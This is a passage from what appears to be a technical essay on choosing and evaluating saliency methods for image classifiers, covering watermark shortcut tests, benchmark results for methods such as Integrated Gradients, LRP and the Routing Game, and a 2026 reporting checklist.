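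When the tests conflict, we therefore suggest comparing the methods on two networks, one trained on images in which a mark predicts the class and one on images in which it doesn't. The evaluator should first remove the mark and confirm that only the first network's output depends on it. The better method is the one whose share of scores on the mark falls more from the first network to the second. If method A puts 60% of its scores on the mark for both networks, and method B puts 35% there for the first and 5% for the second, B is better, even though A's share is higher for the first.

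A method can also react so strongly to a watermark that its scores don't show how much the network depends on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained horse and zebra classifiers on increasing proportions of watermarked images and ranked 12 kinds of image segment by their LRP scores. With 25% of images watermarked, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. When the network relied on the watermark completely and accuracy changed by 50%, the rank had only improved to about 1.5. The high early rank could help someone catch a shortcut before it does much harm, but it is a poor guide to how serious the shortcut is.

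### Rankings from recent benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes patches from ImageNet photographs and checks how well each map predicts the effect. Because this effect is measured rather than known from a planted region, it depends on what replaces the removed patches. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline did best among the methods that work on any network. It beat the version with a zero baseline, even though the test sets patches to zero. Grad-CAM also did well, while adding SmoothGrad worsened every method it was combined with. The highest scores came from networks designed to be interpretable, such as BagNet-33, which scored 0.797.

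*Playing the Network Backward* uses outlines of the objects in 565 photographs. These are a weaker kind of ground truth, because a classifier may use the background. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the paper's own method, the Routing Game, placed 71% of its score inside the outline. γ-LRP and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, each placed 64%, KernelSHAP 57%, SmoothGrad 52% and the gradient 41%. KernelSHAP's highest-scored pixel fell inside the outline most often. But its scores are uniform within a patch, so it was counted as correct if any part of its top patch was inside. It lost the lead when one pixel was drawn at random from that patch.

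Integrated Gradients and LRP each do well on one benchmark, but the benchmarks use different networks and measure different properties. We wouldn't use either ranking to choose between the two methods on a third network.

### What the 2026 checklist adds

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items. The first three cover the question, such as which output the map explains and whether its scores are signed. The next four cover the method, and the last three cover the evidence:

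- R8 asks for the result of a randomisation test, using either random weights or shuffled labels.
- R9 asks for at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability, which is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly.
- R10 asks which known weaknesses could affect the result.

Sarpong and Commey (R8) treat the randomisation test as a condition rather than a ranking, as our second step does. They say that a method largely insensitive to the weights should not, by itself, support strong claims about how a model reasons. They also ask for a separate stability score, which our procedure uses only to set the pass mark.

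A paper can complete the checklist and still leave a conflict between the tests unresolved. In their worked example, Sarpong and Commey report that Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 passes the randomisation test and has an insertion score of 0.74. They don't give the similarity value, the replacement rule for insertion or the score of a random order. On *AgroVisNet*'s images, 0.74 would be far worse than random. The checklist is meant for reporting, and authors who want to justify their choice of method would have to add those details.

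### The case against a fixed procedure

The most serious objection to our procedure is that the tests may measure different properties, in which case no sequence of steps can find the "best" method. Sarpong and Commey say that faithfulness, stability, randomisation checks and usefulness to people are different quantities, and don't assume that any of them covers the others. Binder and colleagues argue that it isn't clear what practical aspect of a well-trained model the top-down randomisation test measures, because nobody deploys a partly randomised network. If they are right, we shouldn't reject a method for failing that test.

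The results for ViT-B/16 in *Playing the Network Backward* support the objection.

| Criterion | Best method | Its score | Gradient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the object (higher is better) | Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.411 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | AttnLRP | 6.43 | 8.08 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | γ-LRP | 4.45 | 6.03 |
| Largest change under slight image noise (lower is better) | Routing Game, default settings | 0.166 | 1.290 |

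The Routing Game with default settings was the most stable method when the image changed slightly. Its maps also stayed the most similar after full randomisation, with a correlation of 0.454. Tuning it to find objects gave a pixel-flipping score of 7.48, while tuning it for faithfulness gave 6.78. Choosing a method by a single procedure would require deciding which of these properties matters, and that depends on how the map will be used.

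We think the objection is right about ranking but not about screening. A radiologist who wants to know whether a network has learned anything about bones can't use a map that would look the same if the network had learned nothing about them, even if the map does well on the deletion test. For most other purposes, the order of our steps is a matter of convenience, and an evaluator with a good reason to care more about stability or the choice of class should check that first. Someone who needs to know both what a small change to a pixel does and what removing it does, as in the three-pixel classifier, should report both maps.
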